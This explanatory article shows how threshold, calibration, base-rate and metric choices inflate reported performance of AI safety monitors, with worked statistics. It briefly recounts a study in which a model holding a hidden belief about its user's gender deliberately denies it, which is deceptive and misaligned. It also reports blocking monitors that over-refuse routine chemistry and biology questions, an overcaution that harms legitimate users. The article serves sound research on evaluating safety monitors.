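# How threshold and calibration choices inflate the reported performance of AI safety classifiers

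## How a monitor's score becomes an alarm

A safety classifier, or monitor, is a program that checks an AI model for one kind of problem. It reads a user's prompt, the model's response, the transcript of a whole conversation, or the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, and returns a score. A higher score means the case looks more like the problem. Someone has to pick a threshold, and every case that scores at or above it raises an alarm. Depending on the system, the company running the model may then block the response, pass the case to a slower and better monitor, or have a person look at it.

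Large AI companies run monitors on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind monitors that Google DeepMind has put into Gemini, its main language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial on production traffic, that system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

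Papers on monitors usually lead with a single figure for how well the monitor works. That figure depends on how well the scores separate problem cases from harmless ones, but also on where the researchers set the threshold, which formula they used to summarize the alarms, and which cases they tested.

### Three kinds of monitor

Misuse monitors look for attempts to get a model to do harm. The simplest is a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around the model's training to refuse such requests. An injected instruction is one that the model might obey after finding it in material it reads on someone's behalf, such as a tool's output. Kramár and colleagues' monitors for cyber attacks had to distinguish requests for help attacking a computer system from requests for help defending one, which can look very similar. Both also resemble ordinary coding questions, which are more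 common than either, so false alarms are hard to avoid here.

Deception monitors try to detect when a model says something it believes is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define lying this way in *Did you lie?*, without requiring intent to deceive. They trained one model to hold a hidden belief that its user is a woman. When the user asked for a translation into French, the model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" for the speaker. When the user asked whether the model thought they were male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the answer and should deny it, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender. That reply looks normal by itself and is a lie only because of what the model believes, so anyone testing a deception monitor needs separate evidence of the belief.

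Hallucination monitors look for unsupported claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model writing a long legal text invented the detail "at his residence in San Diego". The paper's monitor concentrates on names, dates, citations and similar items, which a program can check against the web. The hallucination benchmarks collected in *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) use a narrower standard, counting a claim as a hallucination if the source text given to the model does not support it.

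### Where the score comes from

Three kinds of program can produce the score. The first is a guard model, a language model that developers have trained further to act as a classifier. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example, classifies both prompts and responses. A guard model gives its verdict as text, but the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

A probe is a much smaller monitor that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer while processing a text. It is often just a weighted sum of those numbers, converted to a score between 0 and 1. The model produces its activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model doing the same job. Models process text in tokens (words or pieces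 of words), and each token has its own activations, so the designer has to decide how to combine many values into one score. Taking the mean is simplest, but it dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Obeso and colleagues score every token and give each name or date the highest score among its tokens.

The remaining option is a judge, a general-purpose language model given the case and instructions for grading it. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read whole transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, and rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as an alarm. They chose 8 by rule of thumb and did not tune it.

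Judges tend to give only a few distinct scores, which limits where a threshold can go. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked two judges for the probability that an email was phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 11 different values and GPT-4o returned ten, while a small classifier trained for the task returned 1,176. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict scored 99.8% of its cases at zero or one. Moving the threshold between those two values would change almost none of its verdicts.

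Deployed systems can combine probes and classifiers. Anthropic's system runs a probe on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a separate classifier work together. Each stage has its own threshold. The first can use a loose threshold because an alarm there sends the exchange to the second stage instead of triggering a refusal.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

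Once the threshold is set, every test case is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example that suits a monitor well, with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real problems.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem case | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless case | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

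Most of the usual metrics come straight from these counts.

| Metric | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Share of problem cases that the monitor flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are problem cases | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 80 / 170 = 47% |
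| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the TPR and the share of harmless cases left unflagged | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 160 / 270 = 0.59 |

Many papers call the TPR "recall" or "sensitivity". A monitor's operating point is its TPR and FPR at one fixed threshold, here 80% and 10%. F1 can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the 80 correct alarms, FP the 90 false alarms and FN the 20 misses. F1 does not depend on the 810 harmless cases that the monitor correctly did not flag.

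Precision needs some care, because it depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. Writing b for the base rate,

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

Baygin and colleagues held the TPR at 80% and the FPR at 10% and varied only the share of problem cases. When half the cases were problem cases, precision was 89%. When one in a thousand was, precision fell to 0.8%, so more than 99 alarms in 100 were false. Balanced accuracy stayed at 85% throughout.

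AUROC, another common metric, is calculated from the scores themselves, so it cannot be worked out from the four boxes. It is the probability that a random problem case scores higher than a random harmless case, with ties counting as half. With 100 problem cases and 900 harmless ones, AUROC is the share of the 90,000 possible pairs in which the problem case scores higher, again counting each tie as half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly gets 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, so AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, not at a particular one.

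### Two meanings of calibration

People who build monitors use the word "calibration" for two different jobs.

Threshold calibration means choosing the threshold so that the monitor meets a target FPR. The target is the false-alarm budget, the highest FPR that the intended use can bear, and it has to be settled before testing. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, lay out the procedure for monitors that detect jailbreaks:

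- Collect harmless prompts that will play no part in the final test. These are the calibration set.
- Score all of them, and put the threshold at the score that 99% of them do not exceed (for a budget of 1%). With 1,000 prompts, about ten then lie above it.
- Measure the FPR again on fresh harmless prompts. The result is the realised FPR.

The realised FPR can miss the budget by chance, or because the new prompts differ in kind from those in the calibration set. Threshold transfer refers to whether a threshold keeps its FPR and TPR on another dataset. Setting a threshold from an FPR budget requires no problem cases, which helps because realistic examples of a model lying to hide its goals are scarce.

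Researchers set thresholds in very different ways. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes so that 1% of a model's ordinary answers to everyday instructions would raise an alarm. For its weapons monitors, Anthropic aimed for alarms on 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and misses instead of fixing a false-alarm rate, and they used data deliberately unlike the test data. Other researchers keep a default threshold, often 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tried a range of thresholds on two fine-tuned guard models and found that F1 peaked near 0.1, so a default can also make a monitor look worse than it is.

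Probability calibration means making scores match observed frequencies. If a monitor gives many cases a score of 0.7, about 70% of them should turn out to be real problems. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

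A monitor can do well on one kind of calibration and badly on the other. Baygin and colleagues stretched or squeezed the scores of 5,000 cases without changing their order. All three versions had an AUROC of 0.825 and the same accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but the expected calibration error was about 0.01 in one version and about 0.1 in the other two. The same thing happens with real guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it compared, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of its own model.

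Correcting the probabilities does not fix the false alarms either. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for Claude's phishing scores with an FPR budget of 1%, but the realised FPR was 4%. It was still 4% after they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all scores by a single constant. Rescaling moved the 11 values without reordering them, so the threshold fell between the same two values as before.

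Probability calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Guo and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure. When they pooled the benchmarks, Jev's scores matched the observed frequencies well, with an error of 0.047. Within a typical benchmark, the error rose to 0.168, mainly because Jev's average score differed from the benchmark's base rate.

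An oracle threshold is one that researchers choose using the labels of the same test data they report results on. Nobody can do this in deployment, because new cases arrive without labels.

### An example monitor

A hypothetical monitor can show the effect of the threshold. Suppose its scores for harmless cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for problem cases are normally distributed with mean 2.33 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is the probability that a random problem case scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean 2.33 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41, so the AUROC is Φ(2.33 / 1.41) = 0.95, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Most readers would take that to mean the monitor is very good.

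| Threshold | FPR | TPR | False alarms per 10,000 harmless cases | Misses per 100 problem cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 12.2% | 87.8% | 1,220 | 12 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 22% | 10 | 78 |

The threshold of 1.16 (1.165 before rounding) is halfway between the two means, so the monitor's false alarm rate equals its miss rate. A threshold of 2.33 equals the mean of the problem scores, so half of the problem cases score below it and are missed. A threshold high enough to allow only one false alarm per thousand harmless cases misses almost four in five problem cases.

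Real scores are rarely distributed this neatly. They bunch up at the ends or have long tails, so AUROC alone doesn't determine how well a monitor performs at a given FPR. A real monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 might do much better or worse than this one at an FPR of 1%.

All three rows describe the same monitor, and a paper could truthfully report any of them. Researchers make four choices that can inflate the reported performance. The first is the metric, since a monitor with a high AUROC can have a low TPR at any FPR acceptable in deployment. The second is the threshold, especially if they tune it on the test labels. The third is the test data, because harmless cases in a benchmark may be easier to recognise than the ones real users send. The fourth is how they treat baselines, the existing methods that a new monitor has to beat. The comparison favours the new monitor if only its threshold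 is carefully chosen.

These problems are older than AI safety monitors. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences, on tasks such as detecting malware and network intrusions. It lists ten common pitfalls, including unsuitable metrics, thresholds tuned on test data, unrepresentative data and weak baselines, and found at least three of them in each paper.

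## Deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, and testing enough harmless cases

Suppose a company runs the example monitor on one million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate is then 0.1%, and the three thresholds produce these alarms:

| Threshold | FPR | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 12.2% | about 880 | about 122,000 | 0.7% |
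| 2.33 | 1% | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | about 220 | 999 | 18% |

The threshold of 1.16 gives the best balanced accuracy, 87.8%, but about 139 false alarms for every correct one. At a threshold of 3.09, nearly one alarm in five is correct, but the monitor misses 78% of the harmful conversations. Which threshold a company can accept depends on how common the problem is, what happens after an alarm and how many alarms its staff can handle. The company can find out most of this before anyone tests a monitor and use it to decide how many false alarms to accept.

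### Turning traffic into a budget

Precision depends on the base rate b as well as on the monitor's TPR and FPR. For planning, it is often easier to count the false alarms that come with each correct one:

false alarms per correct alarm = (FPR / TPR) × (1 − b) / b.

At a base rate of 0.1%, (1 − b) / b is 999, so if the company wants half of all alarms to be correct, the TPR has to be 999 times the FPR. The example monitor reaches this ratio at a threshold of about 3.81, where its FPR is 0.007% and its TPR is 7%. It can therefore reach 50% precision only by missing 93% of the harmful conversations.

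Few uses need a precision that high. If people review the alarms, their time limits how many the monitor can usefully raise. If the million conversations are one day's traffic and 20 reviewers can each read 50 conversations a day, they can handle 1,000 alarms. The example monitor raises that many at a threshold of about 3.16, with an FPR of 0.08%. About 800 of the alarms are false and 200 are correct, so the reviewers see 20% of the harmful conversations. With ten times as many reviewers, the threshold could drop to about 2.35, and they would see 49% of the harmful conversations.

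A company can also compare costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The expected cost per conversation is

(1 − b) × FPR × F + b × (1 − TPR) × M.

This is lowest at the score where problem cases are (1 − b)F / (bM) times as likely as harmless ones. For the example monitor, the threshold of 3.09 is best if a miss is about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, 2.33 if it is about 66 times as bad, and 1.16 if it is 999 times as bad. Anyone who picks the threshold with the best balanced accuracy is therefore assuming the ratio of 999, usually without noticing. That could be reasonable for a monitor that looks for help with weapons, but probably not for one that looks for rude language. It is hard to put numbers on how bad each error is, but calculating the ratio that a proposed threshold implies gives people a specific assumption to debate.

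### What happens after an alarm

When an alarm blocks a response automatically, nobody checks it first, so the FPR is a legitimate user's chance of being refused. For this reason, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a low FPR a condition of deployment in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's original jailbreak monitors. Their output monitor scores a response as the model writes it and cuts it off at the first token whose score passes the threshold. A long harmless response has many tokens that could trigger a false alarm, so the limit on false alarms has to apply to whole responses rather than to individual tokens.

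With human review, an alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the user may never know about it. The FPR can therefore be higher than for blocking, as long as the reviewers can keep up and enough of the cases they read are harmful.

An audit after the fact can tolerate even more false alarms, because no user is waiting. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied this setting in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their monitors look for AI agents that have obeyed an injected instruction. Each monitor scores the record of a finished session once, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. By then the agent may already have sent the money or the data, so a TPR of 80% in an audit means that analysts are alerted to 80% of the hijacked sessions, not that they prevent them.

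An alarm can also just trigger a more careful check by another program. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that choose which content a slower reasoning monitor will read. In some cases the slower monitor works in the background while the user already has the response. False alarms at the first stage mostly cost computing power, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a simple formula for the cost:

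total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two,

where f is the share of harmless traffic that stage one passes on.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of Anthropic's newer systems in which the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this version takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of roughly 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving the paper reports.

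One monitor can serve several of these purposes if each has its own threshold. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the example of blocking at an FPR of 0.1%, alerting at 1% and escalating at 10%. A single reported TPR can describe only one of those uses.

### Base rates in tests and in real traffic

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of problem cases than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of monitors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that included both problem and harmless cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers found the papers through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some. Test sets need plenty of attacks to measure the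 TPR, but it is a mistake to report the resulting precision or F1 as if it would carry over to deployment.

Abbasi and colleagues then measured the effect on monitors of their own. One was a logistic regression that counts how often an agent calls each tool and adds ten features of its behaviour, such as the length of the session. They trained and tested it on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data its AUROC was 0.879, its TPR 77.1% and its FPR 19.2%. The test set was about half attacks, which works out to a precision of about 80%. The same operating point gives very different results when attacks are rarer:

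| Share of sessions attacked | Precision | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 250 |

At a 2% attack rate, the monitor would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and about 15 of them would be correct. A stronger monitor, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, raised 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and 23.8% of them were correct. This large reduction in false alarms came with an increase of only 0.057 in AUROC, to 0.936.

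Precision also depended on the choice of harmless cases. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions meant to be difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The reported 7.6% comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. Nobody knows what that share would be for a real company's agents, so the 7.6% is a rough guide at best. The 2% attack rate is also an assumption, and successful hijacks may well be rarer.

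Few measured base rates for real traffic are public. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some, but they concern users in distress, not misuse.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% |

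At the threshold of 3.09, the example monitor would have a precision of about 10% at a base rate of 0.05% and about 2% at 0.01%. So a monitor that looks marginal when one in a thousand conversations is harmful is much worse for most of the problems in this table.

The two columns also differ by a factor of three to seven, which shows why a limit on false alarms needs to specify whether it applies per message, conversation or user. A monitor with an FPR of 0.1% per message would flag about 2% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors were independent. A paper that tests single messages therefore reports a different rate from a company that counts flagged users.

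OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because with events this rare even small differences in measurement can move the numbers a lot. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If a monitor flags a share q of all traffic, the base rate is

b = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the example monitor, with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, flags 1.05% of traffic, the formula gives a base rate of about 0.1%. If the true FPR is 1.05% rather than 1%, the formula gives zero. Estimating a base rate this way requires knowing the FPR to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, or else checking a large sample by hand. A company that cannot do either should calculate precision for a range of base rates, as Abbasi and colleagues did.

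### False alarms on Anthropic's traffic

For misuse, the best public evidence on how many false alarms are acceptable from a blocking monitor comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness in their first prototype, which refused far too many requests. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without monitors. It raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cite that increase as one of the factors that limited the older system's use.

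Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate of their newer system in a month-long shadow deployment that began on December 1, 2025, in which the system scored real traffic but did not act on its verdicts. The rate is substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, as they say, but the two figures come from different monitors, trained for different weapons and run on different traffic. A closer comparison is with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. By that comparison, the final system cut refusals by about a third, rather than the seven eighths implied by the 0.38% figure. It refused slightly more than two intermediate designs, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Its clearest gains were in using less computing power and resisting attackers.

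A flag rate is not quite an FPR either, because it includes correct alarms. The two are close if harmful requests are a negligible share of traffic, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume in their cost calculations. Even if they aren't, there can't be more false alarms than flags, so a flag rate of 0.05% means at most 500 false alarms per million queries. Precision can't be calculated from the flag rate, because nobody has published how many of those flags were correct.

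An average over all traffic can also hide poor performance for some users. The 2025 monitors had an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of school and college exam questions, but 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. If one query in 500 were an advanced chemistry question and the monitor refused a quarter of these, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, but a working chemist would find the model close to useless.

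Biologists also seem to have trouble with false alarms. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a company's post about its own benchmark, reports that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine biology queries more often than test queries with a hidden biosecurity risk. The benchmark could not separate the monitors from the rest of each system, so some refusals may have come from the models themselves. Even so, a company that sells to laboratories probably needs a separate limit on false alarms for scientific questions.

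Test sets can also overstate a monitor's false-positive rate (FPR) on ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included OR-Bench, which has many harmless prompts that look harmful, among their harmless test cases, and expected a significantly higher FPR on it than on typical use. A monitor can have a high FPR on such prompts and still stay within its false-alarm limit on ordinary traffic. It can also flag many harmless questions from chemists despite a low FPR on everyday chat.

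### How many harmless cases a test needs

A budget of 0.1% is only useful if the test can tell 0.1% from 1%, and many tests are too small for that. The simplest case is a test with no false alarms at all. If the true FPR is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is below p, that probability has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

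If a classifier raises no false alarms, it takes 299 harmless cases to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate (FPR) is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. In general, zero false alarms in n cases supports an FPR below about 3/n at that confidence level.

Small tests therefore support only weak claims, even when they look perfect. A web page by seconds0 reports that the safety classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked none of 15 exam questions about computer security. With 95% confidence, that shows only that the rate on such questions was below 18%. Abbasi and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. One of their monitors, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision was 100% at any attack rate. They reported an upper limit of 0.4% on its FPR, and with that FPR its precision at a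 2% attack rate could be as low as 77%. (The monitor had mostly learned quirks of how the benchmark was generated, so even that is generous.)

Once false alarms do turn up, the test has to be larger to support the same claim:

| False alarms observed | Harmless cases needed to show an FPR below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good monitor can easily fail a test this small. A monitor with a true FPR of 0.5%, well within a 1% budget, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a false alarm. A test should therefore be large enough that a monitor can raise several false alarms and still pass.

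Estimating an FPR takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Berlin gives a planning rule. The standard error of a measured rate p is about √(p/n) when p is small, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. If the interval should be no wider than plus or minus a fraction r of p, then

n ≈ 4 / (r²p).

| Target FPR | Cases for ±50% | Cases for ±25% | Cases for ±10% |
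|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

Under this rule, the expected number of false alarms is n × p = 4/r², so a test needs about 64 false alarms to estimate the FPR to within ±25%, whatever the FPR is. Berlin tried a target of 0.01% on credit-card transactions, where harmless cases are plentiful. Of 139,315 legitimate transactions, 13 scored above the threshold, for a measured FPR of 0.0093%, but the 95% interval still ran from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

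Few tests of AI monitors come near these sizes. In announcing its 2025 monitors, Anthropic said that the 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to 19 conversations. This result does not rule out an increase. If the interval around 0.38 is wide enough to include zero, it also reaches about 0.76, so the data are as consistent with a rise of twice the reported size as with no rise.

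Uncertainty about the FPR makes precision uncertain too. Abbasi and colleagues ran a released monitor, AlignmentCheck, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 making the judgements. On recorded sessions from a second benchmark, AgentDojo, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions, which implied a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. But that 3.8% was only about 15 false alarms in 392 harmless sessions. The 95% interval for the precision ran from 20% to 59%, so an analyst could not tell whether most of the alerts would be false.

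### Allowing for chance in the threshold

Chance affects the threshold as well as the test results, although we have treated the threshold as fixed so far. Researchers estimate it from a limited number of harmless cases, and a different calibration set would have given them a different threshold.

Suppose someone has 200 harmless calibration cases and a false positive rate (FPR) limit of 1%, and sets the threshold at the third-highest score, so that two cases (1%) exceed it. The 200 scores divide the scale into 201 intervals, and a new harmless case is equally likely to fall into any of them. Three of the intervals lie above the threshold, so the true FPR averages 3/201, or 1.5%, which is over the limit. Across calibration sets, the true FPR follows a Beta(3, 198) distribution. It lies between about 0.4% and 3.1% for 90% of sets and exceeds 1% for 68% of them.

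More data narrows the range but does not fix the problem. With 1,000 calibration cases and ten of them above the threshold, the true FPR still exceeds 1% in 58% of calibration sets. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same problem in simulated scores much like the example monitor's. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them harmless, and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless cases exceeded it. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several subsets of the data, did no better.

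Their solution belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, an approach that caps one type of error and then makes the other as small as possible. The user picks the budget α and also a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance of going over budget. The procedure runs as follows:

- Set aside n harmless cases that played no part in training the monitor, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
- For each position k in that order, calculate the chance that a threshold at the k-th score has a true FPR above α. This is at most the probability that n − k or fewer of n cases exceed the threshold when each has a chance α of doing so.
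- Choose the lowest position for which that chance is no more than δ.

In symbols, the chance for position k is at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The bound holds whatever the distribution of the scores, and it is exact if no two scores can tie.

Even the highest calibration score may be too low to use as the threshold. Using it requires v(n) = (1 − α)^n to be at most δ, which is the same condition as for a test with zero false alarms. With δ = 5%, the rule therefore needs at least 299 calibration cases for a budget of 1%, and 2,995 for a budget of 0.1%. With fewer, the rule cannot guarantee any threshold, and the user has to find more data or accept a larger budget or tolerance.

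With more data the rule becomes less strict. For a budget of 1% and a tolerance of 5%:

| Calibration cases | Cases allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR | Example monitor's TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 48% |

If the FPR could be set to exactly 1%, the TPR would be 50%. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 1% lowers the TPR by 15 percentage points with 299 harmless cases, but by only about two with 10,000. Harmless cases are usually easier to collect than harmful ones, so collecting more of them is an easy way to improve a monitor's usable performance without changing the monitor.

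Real results vary about as much as the theory predicts. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, tested a detector for watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer hides in a model's output to mark it as AI-generated. The detector's threshold works like a safety monitor's, though it is not a safety monitor in the usual sense. From 1,000 responses without a watermark, they drew 200 at random to set the threshold for a nominal FPR of 5%, then measured the FPR on the other 800. They repeated this 20 times. The measured FPR averaged 4.84%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points, and ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.8 points with these sample sizes. All the responses came from the same model and benchmark, so the spread does not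 reflect any change in the data.

The TPR also varied, averaging 77.8% across the 20 splits with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. A researcher who ran one split could have reported a detection rate well above or below that average, still labelled "5% FPR". In a single split that Samaraweera and Shekhar report in detail, nominal FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% were actually 2.1%, 7.4% and 12.5%. All three were too high because the thresholds came from the same 200 responses. The measured TPRs therefore come from looser thresholds than their labels suggest, which makes the detector look better than it is. This inflation is easy to produce by accident, and readers can spot it only if the paper reports both the nominal and the realised FPR.

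For the Neyman-Pearson rule, Tong and colleagues assume that the harmless cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will be used on. Monitor data often violate these assumptions. A thousand prompts written from 50 templates provide much less information than a thousand unrelated ones, because the monitor will tend to get all the prompts from one template right or wrong together. Even a very large calibration set can't guarantee that the threshold will keep false alarms below the chosen limit on a new kind of traffic.

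The rule also assumes that the calibration cases are harmless. Real traffic is a convenient source, but a few cases will be harmful, and these tend to have high scores. With 10,000 conversations and a budget of 0.1%, the rule allows four cases above the threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, ten of the conversations would be harmful, and the example monitor would score about two of them that high. Those two would use up half the allowance and push the threshold higher than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled cases can make the rule too cautious, and offers a corrected version that picks a lower threshold while still keeping the true FPR within budget with high probability. A simpler remedy is to have someone read the highest-scoring calibration cases before setting the threshold, since usually only a few dozen matter.

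## Choosing the metric: AUROC, balanced accuracy, F1 or detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Once a company has decided what false-positive rate (FPR) it will accept, it needs to know a classifier's true-positive rate (TPR) at that FPR, but papers often lead with a different metric. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to record which metrics appeared in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which specialises in health.

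Accuracy is an unsuitable metric for monitors. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, and the example monitor is less accurate than that at all three of its thresholds. The table below shows the example monitor's scores on the other metrics. Its AUROC is 0.95 in every row. TNR is the true-negative rate, the share of harmless cases left unflagged.

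| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Balanced accuracy | TPR × TNR | F1, half problem cases | F1, 0.1% problem cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 12.2% | 87.8% | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% | 0.745 | 0.495 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

### AUROC

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. FPRs below 1% can therefore add at most 0.01 to the AUROC, and for the example monitor they add about 0.004. More than half of its AUROC comes from FPRs above 50%, where the monitor would flag most harmless conversations.

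If the top 1% of harmless cases scored higher than every problem case, the monitor would catch nothing at any false-positive rate up to 1%, but its AUROC would only fall from 0.950 to 0.946.

Less extreme differences matter too. In the example monitor, the scores of problem cases have a standard deviation of 1. Changing that spread, and moving the mean to keep the AUROC at 0.95, gives very different monitors:

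| Standard deviation of problem scores | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 75% | 62% |

The two monitors tie on AUROC, even though the one with a standard deviation of 2 is worse than the example monitor only at FPRs above about 17%, which few deployments would accept.

AUROC also doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. If every score rose by 0.5 on new data, the example monitor's AUROC would still be 0.95, but its FPR at the threshold of 2.33 would rise from 1% to 3.4%. CMIH's *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2024) warns that reporting only AUROC on a test set can mask a change between the validation data and the test data.

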